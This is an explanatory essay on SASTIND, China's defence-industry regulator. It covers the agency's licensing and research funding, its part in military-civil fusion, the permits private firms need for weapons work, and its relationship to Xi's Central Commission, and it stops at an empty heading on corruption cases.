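# SASTIND's role in China's military-civil fusion policy

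## What is SASTIND, and what is military-civil fusion?

The State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND, 国防科工局) is the Chinese government agency that regulates the defence industry. It is a civilian agency under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the Communist Party's policy of sharing technology, firms, people and money between the civilian and military sectors. SASTIND matters to the policy because it writes rules, licenses producers and funds research that affect how civilian companies and laboratories work with the weapons industry. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys its weapons itself, not through SASTIND.

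### What the agency does

China's State Council (2014), the country's cabinet, makes SASTIND responsible for the nuclear weapon, aerospace, aviation, armament, shipbuilding and electronics industries, and calls supplying the army the agency's top priority. SASTIND maintains the industry's ability to deliver, while another body places the orders. In *Contemporary Chinese Defense Industry Reforms and Civil–Military Integration in Three Key Organizations* (2010), Francis and Puska, two analysts at the American firm Defense Group Inc., summarize SASTIND's official responsibilities as running the defense industry's major projects and preserving its core capabilities.

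SASTIND issues regulations for the defence industry and inspects firms for compliance. Together with the military, it decides which enterprises receive the production licence needed to develop and make weapons. It also sponsors the industry's professional societies and certifies defence laboratories and technology centres, some of them at civilian institutions.

SASTIND also funds research. Beijing Institute of Technology's *国防科工局科研项目* (2022), a guide for the university's researchers, lists six SASTIND programmes, which cover basic defence research, early-stage work on civil space technology, new engines and explosives, supporting components for military products, technical groundwork, and the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel. SASTIND asks institutions what the next call for projects should contain, then publishes the call. Researchers write proposals, and the university checks the form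 and the budget. SASTIND has an evaluation body review the proposals, then makes the final choice. Winners draw up a detailed task statement, which goes through a second review. They report annually, and the project ends with a financial audit and a test of whether the technology meets its targets.

None of this money appears in China's official defence budget. *Keeping Up with the Jundui* (Cheung, 2019), a study of Chinese arms procurement, finds that most funding for defence research comes from other parts of the central budget, especially the part allocated to SASTIND. Although SASTIND buys no weapons, it can therefore influence which weapons technologies are available for the army to buy ten years later.

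In June 2015 SASTIND announced a committee, chaired by SASTIND's director, to advise the leadership on defence research over the next 20 to 30 years. According to Cheung, its members included ten academicians and officials from the ministries of education, science and finance and from the PLA's armament units. At about the same time, SASTIND drew up a programme to strengthen the defence industry's manufacturing base, in line with Made in China 2025, the national plan for advanced manufacturing.

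SASTIND is also the China National Space Administration and the China Atomic Energy Authority, and it uses those names when cooperating with foreign governments and international bodies. The overlap shows in the titles of its director, Shan Zhongde (单忠德). In June 2026, a statement on SASTIND's official WeChat channel, which the Beijing newspaper 新京报 carried in *国防科工局：坚决拥护党中央决定* (2026), identified Shan as director and Party secretary. Six months later, Shan's byline on *推动商业航天健康有序发展* (单, 2026), an article on commercial space in the Party journal *Qiushi*, gave two other posts, vice-minister at MIIT and head of the space administration.

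The article also shows how far the agency reaches into ordinary business. China has more than 650 commercial space companies, and they made 54 of the country's 76 launches in the first ten months of 2026, by Shan's count of commercial missions. Since 2025 a new commercial space department has supervised the sector, so the head of the defence-industry regulator oversees even rocket start-ups with no military customers. Officials vet plans for rocket production lines and engine test stands, carry out safety inspections, and have published a list of major state test facilities that commercial firms may use.

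### From COSTIND to SASTIND

SASTIND's predecessor was the Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND), created in 1982. COSTIND originally employed both soldiers and civilians and oversaw weapons research, production and procurement. In 1998 the leadership split these responsibilities between two bodies of equal standing. The PLA's new General Armament Department became the defense industry's main customer, while a civilian COSTIND stayed under the State Council to manage the industry.

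That parity lasted ten years, until March 2008, when the government merged several existing bodies into larger "super-ministries" and dissolved COSTIND. Most of COSTIND's staff and responsibilities went to the new SASTIND, which the government placed inside MIIT. MIIT was also new, and it absorbed the old Ministry of Information Industry, parts of the national planning commission and the state tobacco monopoly as well.

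This was a clear demotion in rank. COSTIND had been the General Armament Department's equal. Francis and Puska write that under the new protocol after 2008, the Department's equal was MIIT as a whole, and SASTIND's director ranked with a junior deputy. They cite a May 2010 licensing regulation that carried the authority of both the Department and MIIT. Shan's position today fits this pattern, since SASTIND's director is one of several vice-ministers at MIIT.

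Francis and Puska conclude that SASTIND inherited the great majority of COSTIND's regulatory duties. The *Measures for the Implementation of Weaponry Research and Production Licensing* (2010) support this conclusion, making SASTIND responsible for licensing across the country and giving the General Armament Department a supporting role in the reviews. The ministry signed the regulation because it had the rank to do so, but SASTIND handled the licensing.

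Some former COSTIND staff went instead to a separate Civil–Military Integration Promotion Department, which MIIT set up to develop common technical standards for military and civilian products. SASTIND was therefore not the only office in its ministry working on fusion, even from the start. Similarly, in the provinces, local defence-industry offices moved under civilian economic departments and began to answer to those as well as to SASTIND.

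Francis and Puska think the 2008 reorganisation was partly a victory for the military over the civilians, but also a sensible arrangement for a government that wanted the defence industry and the civilian economy to work more closely together, since one ministry now oversaw both. The two readings are compatible, because a regulator can lose rank and still end up closer to the firms that the policy is meant to recruit.

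### Regulator, buyer and makers

Three kinds of organisation share the work of arming the PLA.

- The regulator is SASTIND, a civilian agency. It sets rules for the industry, licenses producers and funds research.
- The buyer is the military. Until the end of 2015 the General Armament Department managed weapons procurement; since then the job has belonged to the Equipment Development Department, which reports to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces.
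- The makers are chiefly the state arms groups, large state-owned conglomerates such as China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) and the tank and artillery builder NORINCO.

When the military decides that it needs a new radar, for example, it sets the requirements and pays for the radar. A CETC institute may well design and build it. SASTIND may have funded some of the underlying research years earlier, and it has a say in whether the producer is allowed to do the work, but it does not choose the radar or sign the purchase contract.

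In practice, these roles overlap more than the list shows. The General Armament Department was both a customer and a regulator. It helped decide who could hold a licence, and it ran its own research programmes. It also favoured the ground forces, which Cheung gives as one reason why its successor, the Equipment Development Department, stood a better chance of managing procurement for all the services. The reform that created the new department did not change SASTIND's position.

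China's arms makers are rich and only partly military. In the mid-2010s there were ten state arms groups, whose combined profits had grown from 15 billion yuan in 2004 to 120 billion in 2015. By Cheung's figures, around half of the industry's revenue came from civilian business, and the share may have reached 80 to 90 percent in sectors such as ordnance and nuclear. The arms groups had been selling to civilians for decades, so the part of fusion the PLA lacked was the entry of civilian firms into weapons work.

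### What military-civil fusion means

Chinese officials rarely define military-civil fusion. In *Military-Civil Fusion Terminology*, a guide for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, Stone (2021) explains that such phrases work rather like slogans, which are easy to remember and open to interpretation. They are ambiguous partly because the two characters that recur in all of them have several meanings. 军 (*jun*) can mean the armed forces, military goods or national defence in general, and 民 (*min*) can mean civilian products, private companies, the people or the whole non-military economy.

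The idea behind military-civil fusion is also found outside China. American writers call it civil-military integration, which Bitzinger, Evron and Yang (2021), in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, describe as combining the defence and civilian industrial bases so that the same technologies, factories and people can serve both. This can happen within one plant, where a single production line makes both kinds of goods; within one company, which keeps the lines separate but shares managers and equipment; or across a whole sector such as shipbuilding, which draws on common research. It appeals to armies because adapting existing technology costs less, takes less time and carries less risk than developing it from scratch. In computing and communications, it also appeals because civilian technology is better.

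Within the Chinese policy, traffic runs in two directions, and each has its own name.

The transfer of military technology to civilian use, 军转民 (*jun zhuan min*), came first. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping told the defence industry to devote at least half its capacity to civilian goods, and during the 1980s the industry spent more than 3 billion yuan on 475 civilian production lines. Stone recounts that this conversion produced Jialing motorcycles, Changan cars and Changhong televisions. In 1988 the state also began to declassify defence patents for commercial use.

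Civilian participation, 民参军 (*min can jun*), brings firms from outside the state arms groups into military research, production and supply. The phrase has been in common use only since 2005. New rules after 2007 allowed private companies to offer research and development services directly to the military, though Francis and Puska still found the ten conglomerates and their subsidiaries dominant in 2010. SASTIND is involved in both directions, but its licences and research grants affect civilian participation most directly.

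### From "combination" to "fusion"

The policy is older than its present name. Party leaders spoke of 军民结合 (*junmin jiehe*), military-civil "combination", in the 1950s, and a 1957 government guideline for the defence industry contained the phrase. It was most prominent under Deng in the 1980s, when it chiefly meant that arms factories should also make civilian goods. English-language authors often translate both this term and the newer one as "civil-military integration", so readers can easily miss the change.

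The term "fusion" came into use under Hu Jintao, China's second paramount leader after Deng. Hu's report to the 2007 Party congress called for a fusion-style path of development with Chinese characteristics. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in March 2015, and in January 2017 the Party created a Central Commission under Xi to direct it.

An enthusiastic executive at China's state aero-engine company, quoted by Stone, compares "combination" to a mechanical joining of parts and "fusion" to a chemical reaction. More concretely, fusion has a wider scope. Combination mostly concerned factories and what they produced, while fusion, as the Chinese strategist Jiang Luming describes it, also covers education, emergency management and logistics-style social services, along with newer fields such as space, cyberspace and artificial intelligence. Bitzinger and colleagues also consider the new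 programme far more ambitious than its predecessors, but they are not certain it will do better. They judge that the attempts made between the early 1980s and 2017 had little effect because civilian and military authorities never managed to form and carry out a strategy for integration.

In recent years officials have used the term less. Xi listed fusion among the country's main strategies in his report to the 2017 Party congress, but in the 2022 report he left the phrase out and referred to an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". A small, recent example is the article on commercial space, in which Shan, who heads the defence-industry regulator, discusses private rocket companies, shared state test facilities and national strategy at length without mentioning military-civil fusion.

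Nobody outside the leadership can say with confidence why the wording changed. One explanation is that Beijing wanted to avoid a term that attracted foreign sanctions. In May 2020, for example, Washington barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion". Another is that officials began to describe the policy by its goal. Stone noted before the 2022 congress that Xi described the ultimate aim of fusion as a unified military-civil system of strategies and capabilities, which is very close to the later wording. Both explanations may be true, and neither implies that Beijing has given up the policy. The Party's constitution, which delegates amended at the 2022 congress, still lists military-civil fusion among the strategies the Party is to carry out.

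## What does a private firm need before it can do weapons work, and what has SASTIND changed?

A private company that wants to make weapons or weapon parts in China may need four approvals: a secrecy qualification, a quality certificate, a production licence and registration as an army supplier. SASTIND issues only the production licence. Between 2000 and 2018, regulators cut the list of products that require a licence from about 4,900 to 285, so many component makers probably no longer need one. The other three checks remain, although the authorities accept simpler proof from some companies.

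### Four approvals for one drone-parts maker

A hypothetical private company makes flight controllers, the small computers that keep a drone stable, for farming and filming models. It now wants to supply them for a military drone.

The company would probably start with the secrecy qualification, because without it the company cannot read classified contracts or bid for them. The Secrecy Law requires a review of any enterprise whose weapons work involves state secrets. The state secrecy authorities lead the review, and SASTIND and the military take part. T/BMCA 006 (2022), a Beijing trade association's standard for consultants who coach companies that want to supply the army, lists the evidence a company should have ready: a committee or group in charge of secrecy, signed undertakings from staff who handle secrets, a register of its computers and a procedure for reporting leaks. A company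 without the qualification can give the army a written secrecy undertaking instead, so a maker of unclassified parts may be able to skip this step.

Companies that do handle secrets also need approval for some routine business decisions. *国防科工局行政审批事项公开目录*, SASTIND's public list of its approvals (2014), includes permission to put a foreigner in a post with access to secrets, to let core staff travel abroad privately, and to open secret premises to outsiders. A drone start-up with foreign engineers and overseas customers might find these rules more difficult than the initial inspection.

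The quality certificate covers how the company works rather than any single product. The company must meet GJB 9001C, a military quality management standard that the Equipment Development Department issued in May 2017. It has to show that it reviews its designs, can trace its parts and gives its inspectors independent authority. The army looks at quality management in every supplier it registers, even if the product needs no licence.

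The company needs a production licence from SASTIND only if its flight controllers appear in the licence catalogue.

Registration as an army supplier (装备承制单位资格) is the army's own check, and puts the company in the directory from which the military buys. The company submits an application form with its evidence, and reviewers make a preliminary visit. The company then corrects the faults they found, resubmits its papers and receives a formal inspection. The reviewers cover legal status, technical ability, quality, finances, contract record and secrecy. They want three years of audited accounts and six financial ratios, including debt and sales growth. The consultants' standard also tells applicants to collect patents, instrument calibration records, tax receipts and proof of charitable giving. Companies and institutes that sell help with applications wrote the standard together with the association,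 and the existence of this business suggests that the paperwork is heavy.

Registration also brings continuing supervision by military representatives, the officers the army assigns to its suppliers. Under GJB 11060 (2023), a military standard in force since October 2023, they watch for changes in a supplier's ownership, key engineers, equipment and premises. They report a restructuring or stock-market listing to their superiors as a major event. A venture-funded company changes its shareholders with every funding round, while a state factory may go years without any of these events.

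The flight-controller maker could also sell to the company that builds the drone. Registered contractors must assess their own main suppliers, and the military representatives check how they do it.

### How the production licence works

Under State Council regulations from 2008, a firm needs a licence only to research or produce items in the catalogue. MIIT's 2010 measures set out the procedure and divide licences into two classes.

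A company applies to SASTIND for a first-class licence, and SASTIND reviews the application with help from the provincial defence-industry office on the site visit. A company applies to the provincial office for a second-class licence, and that office reviews the application and sends its opinion to SASTIND. SASTIND issues and revokes both classes of licence. The provincial office supervises the second-class holders in its territory, investigates unlicensed producers and proposes penalties to SASTIND.

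The army's General Armament Department supported licensing by reviewing applications. Under the *Measures for the Implementation of Weaponry Research and Production Licensing*, it also drew up the catalogue with SASTIND, gave its opinion on penalties and sent military representatives on site visits. A company could therefore face the same military customer both during licensing and when it applied to become a supplier.

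A licence holder must apply for renewal at least six months before its licence expires. If it wants to stop instead, it must give SASTIND the same notice in writing and keep working until SASTIND and the army have made other arrangements. This rule is presumably meant to prevent a sole supplier from abandoning a missile programme. A commercial company might hesitate to accept such an obligation for a small military order.

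### The opening, from 2007 to 2018

Officials began by explaining the permits to private companies. In 2007 SASTIND's predecessor, COSTIND, issued guiding opinions on the "non-publicly owned sector", which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2007), has translated. COSTIND argued that private companies would bring competition, speed up technical progress and improve weapons development. On 30 July it sent provincial offices a companion text, *Guide to the Participation of the Non-Publicly Owned Sector in National Defense* (2007), which gave detailed instructions on the permits but did not remove any of the checks.

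In 2012 SASTIND and the General Armament Department issued opinions, translated by CSET (2012), that opened four areas to private capital: weapons research and production, defence-industry construction, the restructuring of state arms enterprises, and dual-use technology. The two agencies promised private investors the same treatment as state enterprises on entry, competition for work and tax, but also tighter security and supervision.

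Private investors could buy into the defence industry, but they still faced limits. SASTIND's 2014 list shows that investors needed its approval for defence projects in a "restricted" category, even if they used no government funds. For projects in an "open" category, they only had to file a notice. An enterprise also needed SASTIND's permission to sell or lease out important weapons-making equipment that the state had paid for.

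In a 2014 policy document, officials described the permit system's four checks as poorly connected, with cumbersome reviews, long approval times and high entry thresholds (CSET translation, 2014). They wanted fewer duplicate reviews and common application points by the end of 2014. By the end of 2015 they wanted a significant rise in both the number of private companies doing weapons work and the level of that work.

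The largest change SASTIND itself made was to cut the licence catalogue. Wei Zhe (卫喆, 2019), an analyst at the broker Huachuang Securities, traces the cuts in *2018年武器装备科研生产许可目录正式发布，军民深度融合进一步推进*, citing the army newspaper *PLA Daily* for the 2018 announcement.

| Catalogue | Items | Classes | Issued by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts, about 2000 | about 4,900 | not given | not given |
| September 2015 | 755 | 11 | SASTIND and the General Armament Department |
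| December 2018 | 285 | 7 | SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department |

The 2015 version was about two-thirds shorter than the 2005 version. SASTIND and the army dropped ordinary military vehicles, along with many subsystems that had little effect on fighting performance, such as weather radar and ships' steering controls. For special materials, they generally kept only a second-class licence for production, so that outside laboratories could help with the research. They retained items that affected strategic security, public safety or state secrets, as well as core components on which a weapon's performance depended.

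In 2018 they kept only items that significantly affect national strategic security or public safety. They removed most entries for individual devices and components, along with ordinary military electronic equipment and electronic parts. They also removed the classes for special electromechanical equipment, special materials and the management of major projects. Missiles and launch vehicles stayed. Our flight-controller maker would therefore probably need no production licence today, while a company building complete missiles still would.

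Minsheng Securities' *科研生产许可目录正式发布，军品市场进一步开放* (2019) gives the same figures for 2018, and the reported cut of 62 percent matches the two item counts. The longer comparison, from 4,900 to 285, is a less exact measure of opening because some of the fall came from merging entries rather than removing products from the list. In 2015, for example, officials merged the missile and rocket classes and combined electronics entries that had been spread across aircraft, ships and ordnance. Abolishing whole classes of equipment and materials was still a real change.

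Political pressure from the Party's Central Commission accelerated a policy that was already under way. In October 2018 the Commission called for far fewer approvals and lower entry thresholds, the state news agency Xinhua (新华社, 2018) reported, and the new catalogue came out ten weeks later. SASTIND and the army had made the 2015 cuts before the Commission existed.

### What changed after the cuts

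Leaving the catalogue did not necessarily end official oversight. A lighter procedure, filing (备案), exists alongside the licence. An annex to a Beijing city government notice from about the end of 2019 lists the papers that "filed" enterprises must show inspectors, including accounts, customers' opinions of the company's performance, and information on staff and equipment. An enterprise may offer a secrecy agreement with its customer in place of a secrecy certificate, and another quality certificate in place of the military one. Filing looks designed for producers that no longer need a licence, although the annex does not define who must file. If so, these producers would be inspected afterwards instead of needing permission in advance.

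The army now supervises quality management and supplier registration together. Under the 2023 standard, military representatives use one annual plan and one record sheet for both, which should save a company some duplicate visits. This does not prove that the two have been merged into a single certificate, because the standard still treats the quality system and supplier status as separate subjects and allows for outside quality audits.

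The Equipment Development Department also launched a trial for companies whose business is mainly civilian, such as makers of commercial drone parts. Grevatt's article for the defence publisher Janes, *China launches 'deregulation trial' for private sector defence contractors*, places the trial within the 2021–25 national plan. The department created a separate registration procedure to reduce these companies' paperwork and intended to extend it if the trial worked. The trial changed the army's supplier register, so it was the army's reform rather than SASTIND's.

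The same is true of the main recent rule changes. *China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations* (Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez) describes ordering rules that Xi Jinping signed and that took effect in November 2021, though few details became public. In February 2025 Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, signed revised regulations on military equipment research, effective 1 March. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised rules on military equipment research* (2025) lists their subjects as quality control, costs, acceptance of finished work, support measures, safety and confidentiality. The revised regulations affect how a company carries out a military research project, whereas SASTIND's licence affects whether it may make a particular product.

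### Have more private companies entered?

The number of civilian companies listed on the stock market that do military work rose from 25 in 2014 to 143 in 2024, and their share of the industry rose from 37 to 59 percent. The Shanghai magazine *Xinmin Weekly* reported these figures in December 2025, citing AVIC Securities, a broker that belongs to the state aircraft group.

These figures show that many more listed companies now do some military business, but not how much each one does. A company counts once whether weapons provide 2 percent of its revenue or 90 percent. A supplier that was already selling to the army enters the count when it goes public. The figures exclude unlisted companies, which include most small firms.

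If the percentages are shares of all listed defence companies, as seems likely, the total grew from about 68 to about 242. The number of other listed defence companies, mostly state-owned, must then have risen from about 43 to about 99. Defence listings were growing generally, so the catalogue cuts cannot explain the entire increase. *Xinmin Weekly* gives lower entry thresholds as one cause and China's effort to replace foreign technology with domestic products as another.

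There is some evidence that private firms now do more demanding weapons work. *Xinmin Weekly* reports that Long Hongshan, a former chief engineer of SASTIND, has argued that private participants have moved from supplying parts to integrating subsystems and even designing whole systems. Long sees a growing role for private capital in small and unmanned systems. The magazine's main example is Lingkong Tianxing, a private company that developed a low-cost missile, the Yukongji-1000, using automated production lines from the car industry and automotive-grade chips. A former regulator has reason to present the policy favourably, and a company can develop a missile without the PLA buying it. Still, private companies could not have displayed complete missiles if officials had confined them to spare parts. The magazine describes only a few private companies as leading whole projects.

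### The barriers that remain

Private firms and military buyers can now find information about each other more easily. The army runs a procurement website, the state arms groups have their own tender platforms, and MIIT and SASTIND (工业和信息化部, 2018) have compiled a directory that recommends civilian technology to military buyers. But the websites list only the needs that buyers are willing to publish. For classified work, a newcomer still has to invest in secrecy controls before it knows whether there will be an order.

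Tax is a less obvious problem, and the catalogue cuts may have made it worse. Qualifying military goods are exempt from value-added tax, which was 16 percent when the 2018 catalogue appeared. To qualify, a producer must hold a production licence and have its contract on an official exemption list, which SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department help compile and the finance and tax authorities approve. Wei argues that products outside the catalogue can still qualify through an application to SASTIND. However, a company whose only military product was removed from the catalogue may no longer have the required licence.

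Assuming a 40 percent gross margin and no increase in prices, Wei estimates that a company with 500 million yuan of newly taxable military sales would owe about 34 million in value-added tax and lose about 29 million in net profit. Minsheng Securities also expected some companies to pay more tax in the short term. It thought those with core technology and strong bargaining power would cope best, but a small supplier has little bargaining power with a large state customer.

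Military pricing adds to the difficulty. The army manages the prices of some equipment, and suppliers must document their quotations and account for how they spend contract money. Commercial drone makers normally set their own prices and keep their costs private. At the start of 2019 both brokers were still waiting for military pricing reform, and Minsheng expected it to raise the profits of the companies that assemble finished weapons. Most of those companies are state-owned. Slow payment was also a problem. At its October 2018 meeting, the Central Commission listed payment, tax refunds and permit procedures as processes that needed improvement.

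The state arms groups remain the biggest obstacle for private firms because they are often both customer and competitor. They assess and choose their own suppliers, and their institutes may already make the part a private firm wants to sell. The Central Commission asked them in 2018 to open up "in an orderly way", which left them considerable freedom over the pace. SASTIND can take flight controllers off the catalogue, but that does not oblige an arms group to buy them from a private firm.

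## Who directs the policy, SASTIND or the Central Commission?

The Central Commission directs military-civil fusion, and SASTIND carries out the part that concerns the defence industry. Before the Party set up the Commission in 2017, dozens of civilian and military bodies shared responsibility for the policy, and none of them could give orders to the rest.

### Why the Party wanted a commission

In 2010 the State Council and the Central Military Commission issued opinions on weapons research and production, which were the main guideline on fusion in that field until 2015. According to *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms* (Lafferty 2019), the recipients included every provincial government, the State Council's ministries, the armed police, the PLA's services and general departments, and three military academies and universities. The two issuing bodies told "relevant departments" to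 work out the methods and coordinate with each other, but did not specify who was responsible for what. By one Chinese count, at least 20 institutions had managerial duties.

MIIT's promotion department, which had taken in some of COSTIND's staff, was the highest government body that worked only on military-civil fusion, but it could not enforce policy. The institutes it was supposed to bring together answered to higher-ranking agencies, which, according to Lafferty, included the science ministry, the planning commission and SASTIND. The department mostly passed on information and arranged introductions.

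In 2012 the government set up a coordinating group led by MIIT. It met every year and included senior officials from 23 civilian and military departments. The members told each other what they were doing, but they all held the same rank, so none could overrule another.

A 2012–13 inquiry sponsored by the Chinese Academy of Engineering found that individual industries and departments were each following their own fusion strategy. Arms makers with long experience in civilian markets focused on selling to civilians and made little effort to use civilian suppliers. Xi complained that officials were not pursuing fusion intensely enough and that it lacked unified management from the top.

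Lafferty suggests that Beijing had put up with this for so long because fusion affects only some of what each ministry and each branch of the army does, and an agency with authority over a small part of everyone's work seemed impractical.

### What the Central Commission is

The Politburo announced the Commission on 22 January 2017. IBTimes UK's *Chinese President Xi Jinping to head new commission* quotes a description of its task as "decision-making, deliberation and coordination of major issues" in military-civil fusion. Xi chairs it, and its initial deputy chairs were Premier Li Keqiang, Liu Yunshan and Zhang Gaoli, all members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership. The two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, Xu Qiliang and Fan Changlong, also sat on the Commission.

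Zhang Gaoli also headed the Commission's office, a job that usually goes to someone less senior. His executive deputy director was Jin Zhuanglong, a missile engineer who had been a deputy director of COSTIND, the defence-industry regulator, before running Comac, the state airliner maker.

Four sessions are on public record. Lafferty lists the first three, and Xinhua's *President Xi urges deeper military-civilian integration* (2018) covers the last.

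| Session | Known decisions and demands |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | First meeting |
| 22 September 2017 | Adopted the defence industry's plan for 2016–20, guidelines on fusion in that industry and in military logistics, and a draft regulation on economic projects closely related to defence |
| March 2018 | Demanded faster removal of barriers to civilian participation, and reform of arms procurement, military pricing and tax |
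| 15 October 2018 | Passed a guideline on the rule of law in fusion; demanded fewer approvals and more competitive procurement |

Xinhua called both the September 2017 and the October 2018 sessions the "second", presumably because the count restarted after the October 2017 Party congress.

Xi stated the purpose in a text dated 20 June 2017, the month of the first meeting. He called it "of the utmost importance to strengthen centralized and unified leadership", in the English version given in China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2017).

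### How its decisions reach SASTIND

SASTIND reports to the State Council through MIIT, while the Equipment Development Department reports to the Central Military Commission, so the two lines of command meet only at the top of the Party. This affects licensing because SASTIND cannot revise the licence catalogue without the army. Before 2017, if SASTIND and the department disagreed, no body below the top leadership had clear authority over both.

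The Commission brings together the heads of the civilian and military chains of command. The premier runs the State Council, while Xi leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which the generals help run. Once they agree, each side can pass the decision down its own chain as an ordinary instruction. SASTIND then receives it from the State Council, its normal superior.

The Party, the government and the military sometimes issue orders together. In February 2018, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee, the State Council and the Central Military Commission issued a joint circular, according to Xinhua's *China to clear outdated regulations on military-civilian integration* (2018). The circular ordered a review of 40 years of regulations to find those that stopped technology, people, capital and information from moving between the military and civilian sectors.

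The Party also has a more direct hold on SASTIND because the agency's director serves as its Party secretary. A director who ignored a decision by a commission under Xi would be breaking Party discipline, regardless of the ministry's formal structure.

### Tracing one reform down the chain

The 2018 cut to the licence catalogue shows how this works in practice, although one link in the chain is an inference.

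The chain starts with the Central Commission's September 2017 session. Xinhua's *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development* (2017) reports that the Commission adopted, rather than just discussed, the guidelines on fusion in the defence industry. The Commission also called for lower entry thresholds, according to *promoting civil–military collaboration*, a summary by the consultancy China Policy.

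On 4 December the State Council published opinions on the same subject (General Office document no. 91 of 2017). These appear to be the same guidelines. Zhao (2017), in *Private firms to get more military contracts*, reports that the Commission had "reviewed and passed" the text in late September, and Lafferty gives a matching title for the September document. Officials may have edited the text in the ten weeks before publication.

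China's State Council (2017) said in its English summary that it would reduce permits for weapons production and simplify entry and exit. It would also let private capital take shares in defence companies as they restructured, except in special fields such as strategic weapons. *More military technologies targeted for civilian sector to boost economy* (Hu, 2017) reports that Shi Haiming, an academic at the army's National University of Defense Technology, expected officials to replace permit approvals before entry with reviews afterwards, again except for strategic weapons.

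SASTIND held a news conference two days after the opinions were published to explain how it would carry them out. Its chief engineer, Long Hongshan, said it would let private companies design and make more kinds of military equipment and would simplify the review of their applications. According to Zhao's report, SASTIND also promised to treat state and private companies equally when allocating state funds, and to write rules for open bidding and for outsourcing weapons, subsystems and components.

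On 27 December 2018 SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department issued the shorter catalogue. The link between the documents is less clear here. According to Wei, the army newspaper credited the cut to Xi's instruction to tear down barriers, the fusion strategy and the State Council's general campaign against red tape, but did not mention the 2017 opinions. The cut did what the opinions had called for, and it came ten weeks after the Commission repeated the demand, so it is reasonable to infer that the demand led to the cut. It is harder to know what would have happened without the Commission, because SASTIND and the army had begun cutting the catalogue before the Commission existed, and the campaign against red tape also applied to agencies that had nothing to do with weapons.

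### Did SASTIND lose power or gain it?

The Commission arguably reduced SASTIND to an implementer. In 2012 SASTIND and the General Armament Department opened four areas of defence work to private capital under their own names. Five years later a higher body issued the equivalent document, and SASTIND's chief engineer explained to reporters how the agency would comply. Lafferty describes the intended system similarly, with top-level bodies making policy, inter-ministerial groups letting officials consult each other, and departments carrying out the decisions.

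But SASTIND had less authority to lose than this suggests, because it never directed fusion outside the defence industry. Even the 2010 opinions on weapons research came from the State Council and the Central Military Commission. It is also unclear who wrote the 2017 text. Its subject is the industry that SASTIND regulates, so SASTIND staff probably drafted some of it. If so, the Central Commission was backing proposals that came partly from SASTIND.

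The opposite argument is that the Commission gave SASTIND the backing it needed against the state arms groups. Rules on open bidding and outsourcing like those Long promised would limit the groups' freedom to keep work for their own institutes, and a regulator could impose them much more easily with Xi's commission behind it.

There is little evidence that SASTIND used this backing. Long encouraged private companies to approach the arms groups and said that SASTIND's local branches would send the groups information about possible suppliers. This help is useful, but an arms group can take the information and keep buying from itself, and the Commission asked the groups only for an "orderly" opening. There is no well-known public case of SASTIND forcing an arms group to give work to an outsider, which would be much better evidence.

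Lafferty's account of incentives helps explain why. The Commission gave the policy higher authority but inherited the same sprawling institutions. Party leaders seemed to expect obedience without admitting that their orders might go against the interests of the people receiving them. If an arms group's own institute makes flight controllers, the group's manager loses revenue by buying them from a start-up. A provincial official may care more about local growth than about the PLA's supply of components. Chinese officials and analysts tend to blame such behaviour on a superficial understanding of fusion and recommend better education. If Lafferty is right, education will not help much, because the manager already understands the policy.

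Goto (2026), in *習近平政権の国防産業政策*, makes a broader version of this point. Goto, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, sees centralisation under Xi as the premise of China's defence-industry policy and the market as a means of strengthening the industry. Centralisation helps the market, for example when leaders order officials to admit private firms, but it also distorts free competition and so can weaken the market's intended benefits. Goto thinks Xi is turning to law to deal with problems that centralisation and the market have failed to solve. The Commission's 2018 guideline on the rule of law fits this argument, though Goto adds that Xi also values law as a way to turn the leadership's wishes into policy.

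The Commission's influence over permits should therefore be judged separately from its influence over the arms groups. SASTIND and the army already controlled the catalogue, so pressure from the Commission could produce results within months. Competition for subcontracts depends on thousands of purchasing decisions inside the arms groups, and the Commission seems to have achieved less there.

### The Commission drops out of view

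The Commission's latest clearly reported session appears to have been on 15 October 2018, when Wang Huning and Han Zheng attended as deputy chairs, according to Xinhua. The Commission may have kept meeting in private. The lack of public reports coincides with declining use of the term "military-civil fusion" in official documents. Ho's *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* noted that the government's annual work report had mentioned the policy since 2014 but left it out in 2020. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found at least ten mentions in the five-year plan unveiled in 2016 and none in the next one. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, told the magazine that American officials had deliberately talked about the policy more and "made it radioactive".

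Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and Building of China's Strategic Power*, goes further and concludes that Beijing had shelved fusion by the end of the decade. Cheung considers its successor, "national strategic integration", an even bigger effort to join the economy, technology and national security. The Commission seems to have survived the change of name. *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, an undated study from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes the Commission as responsible for the successor policy's top-level design. That description is better evidence of the Commission's formal role than of how active it is.

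It is also unclear who runs the Central Commission's office. Jin, who had managed the Commission's daily business, left in July 2022 to head MIIT, SASTIND's parent ministry, and Beijing does not appear to have announced a successor at the office. After some months out of public sight, Jin lost the ministry's top Party post in February 2025 and the minister's job in April. On 29 October 2026 the Central Committee confirmed Jin's expulsion from the Party for "serious violations of discipline and law".

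Meanwhile, the army has continued to make its own rules. The revised regulations on military equipment research took effect in March 2025 and contain 49 articles in eight chapters, according to the trade publication Army Technology (2025). SASTIND cannot relax them for private companies.

### Corruption cases at SASTIND

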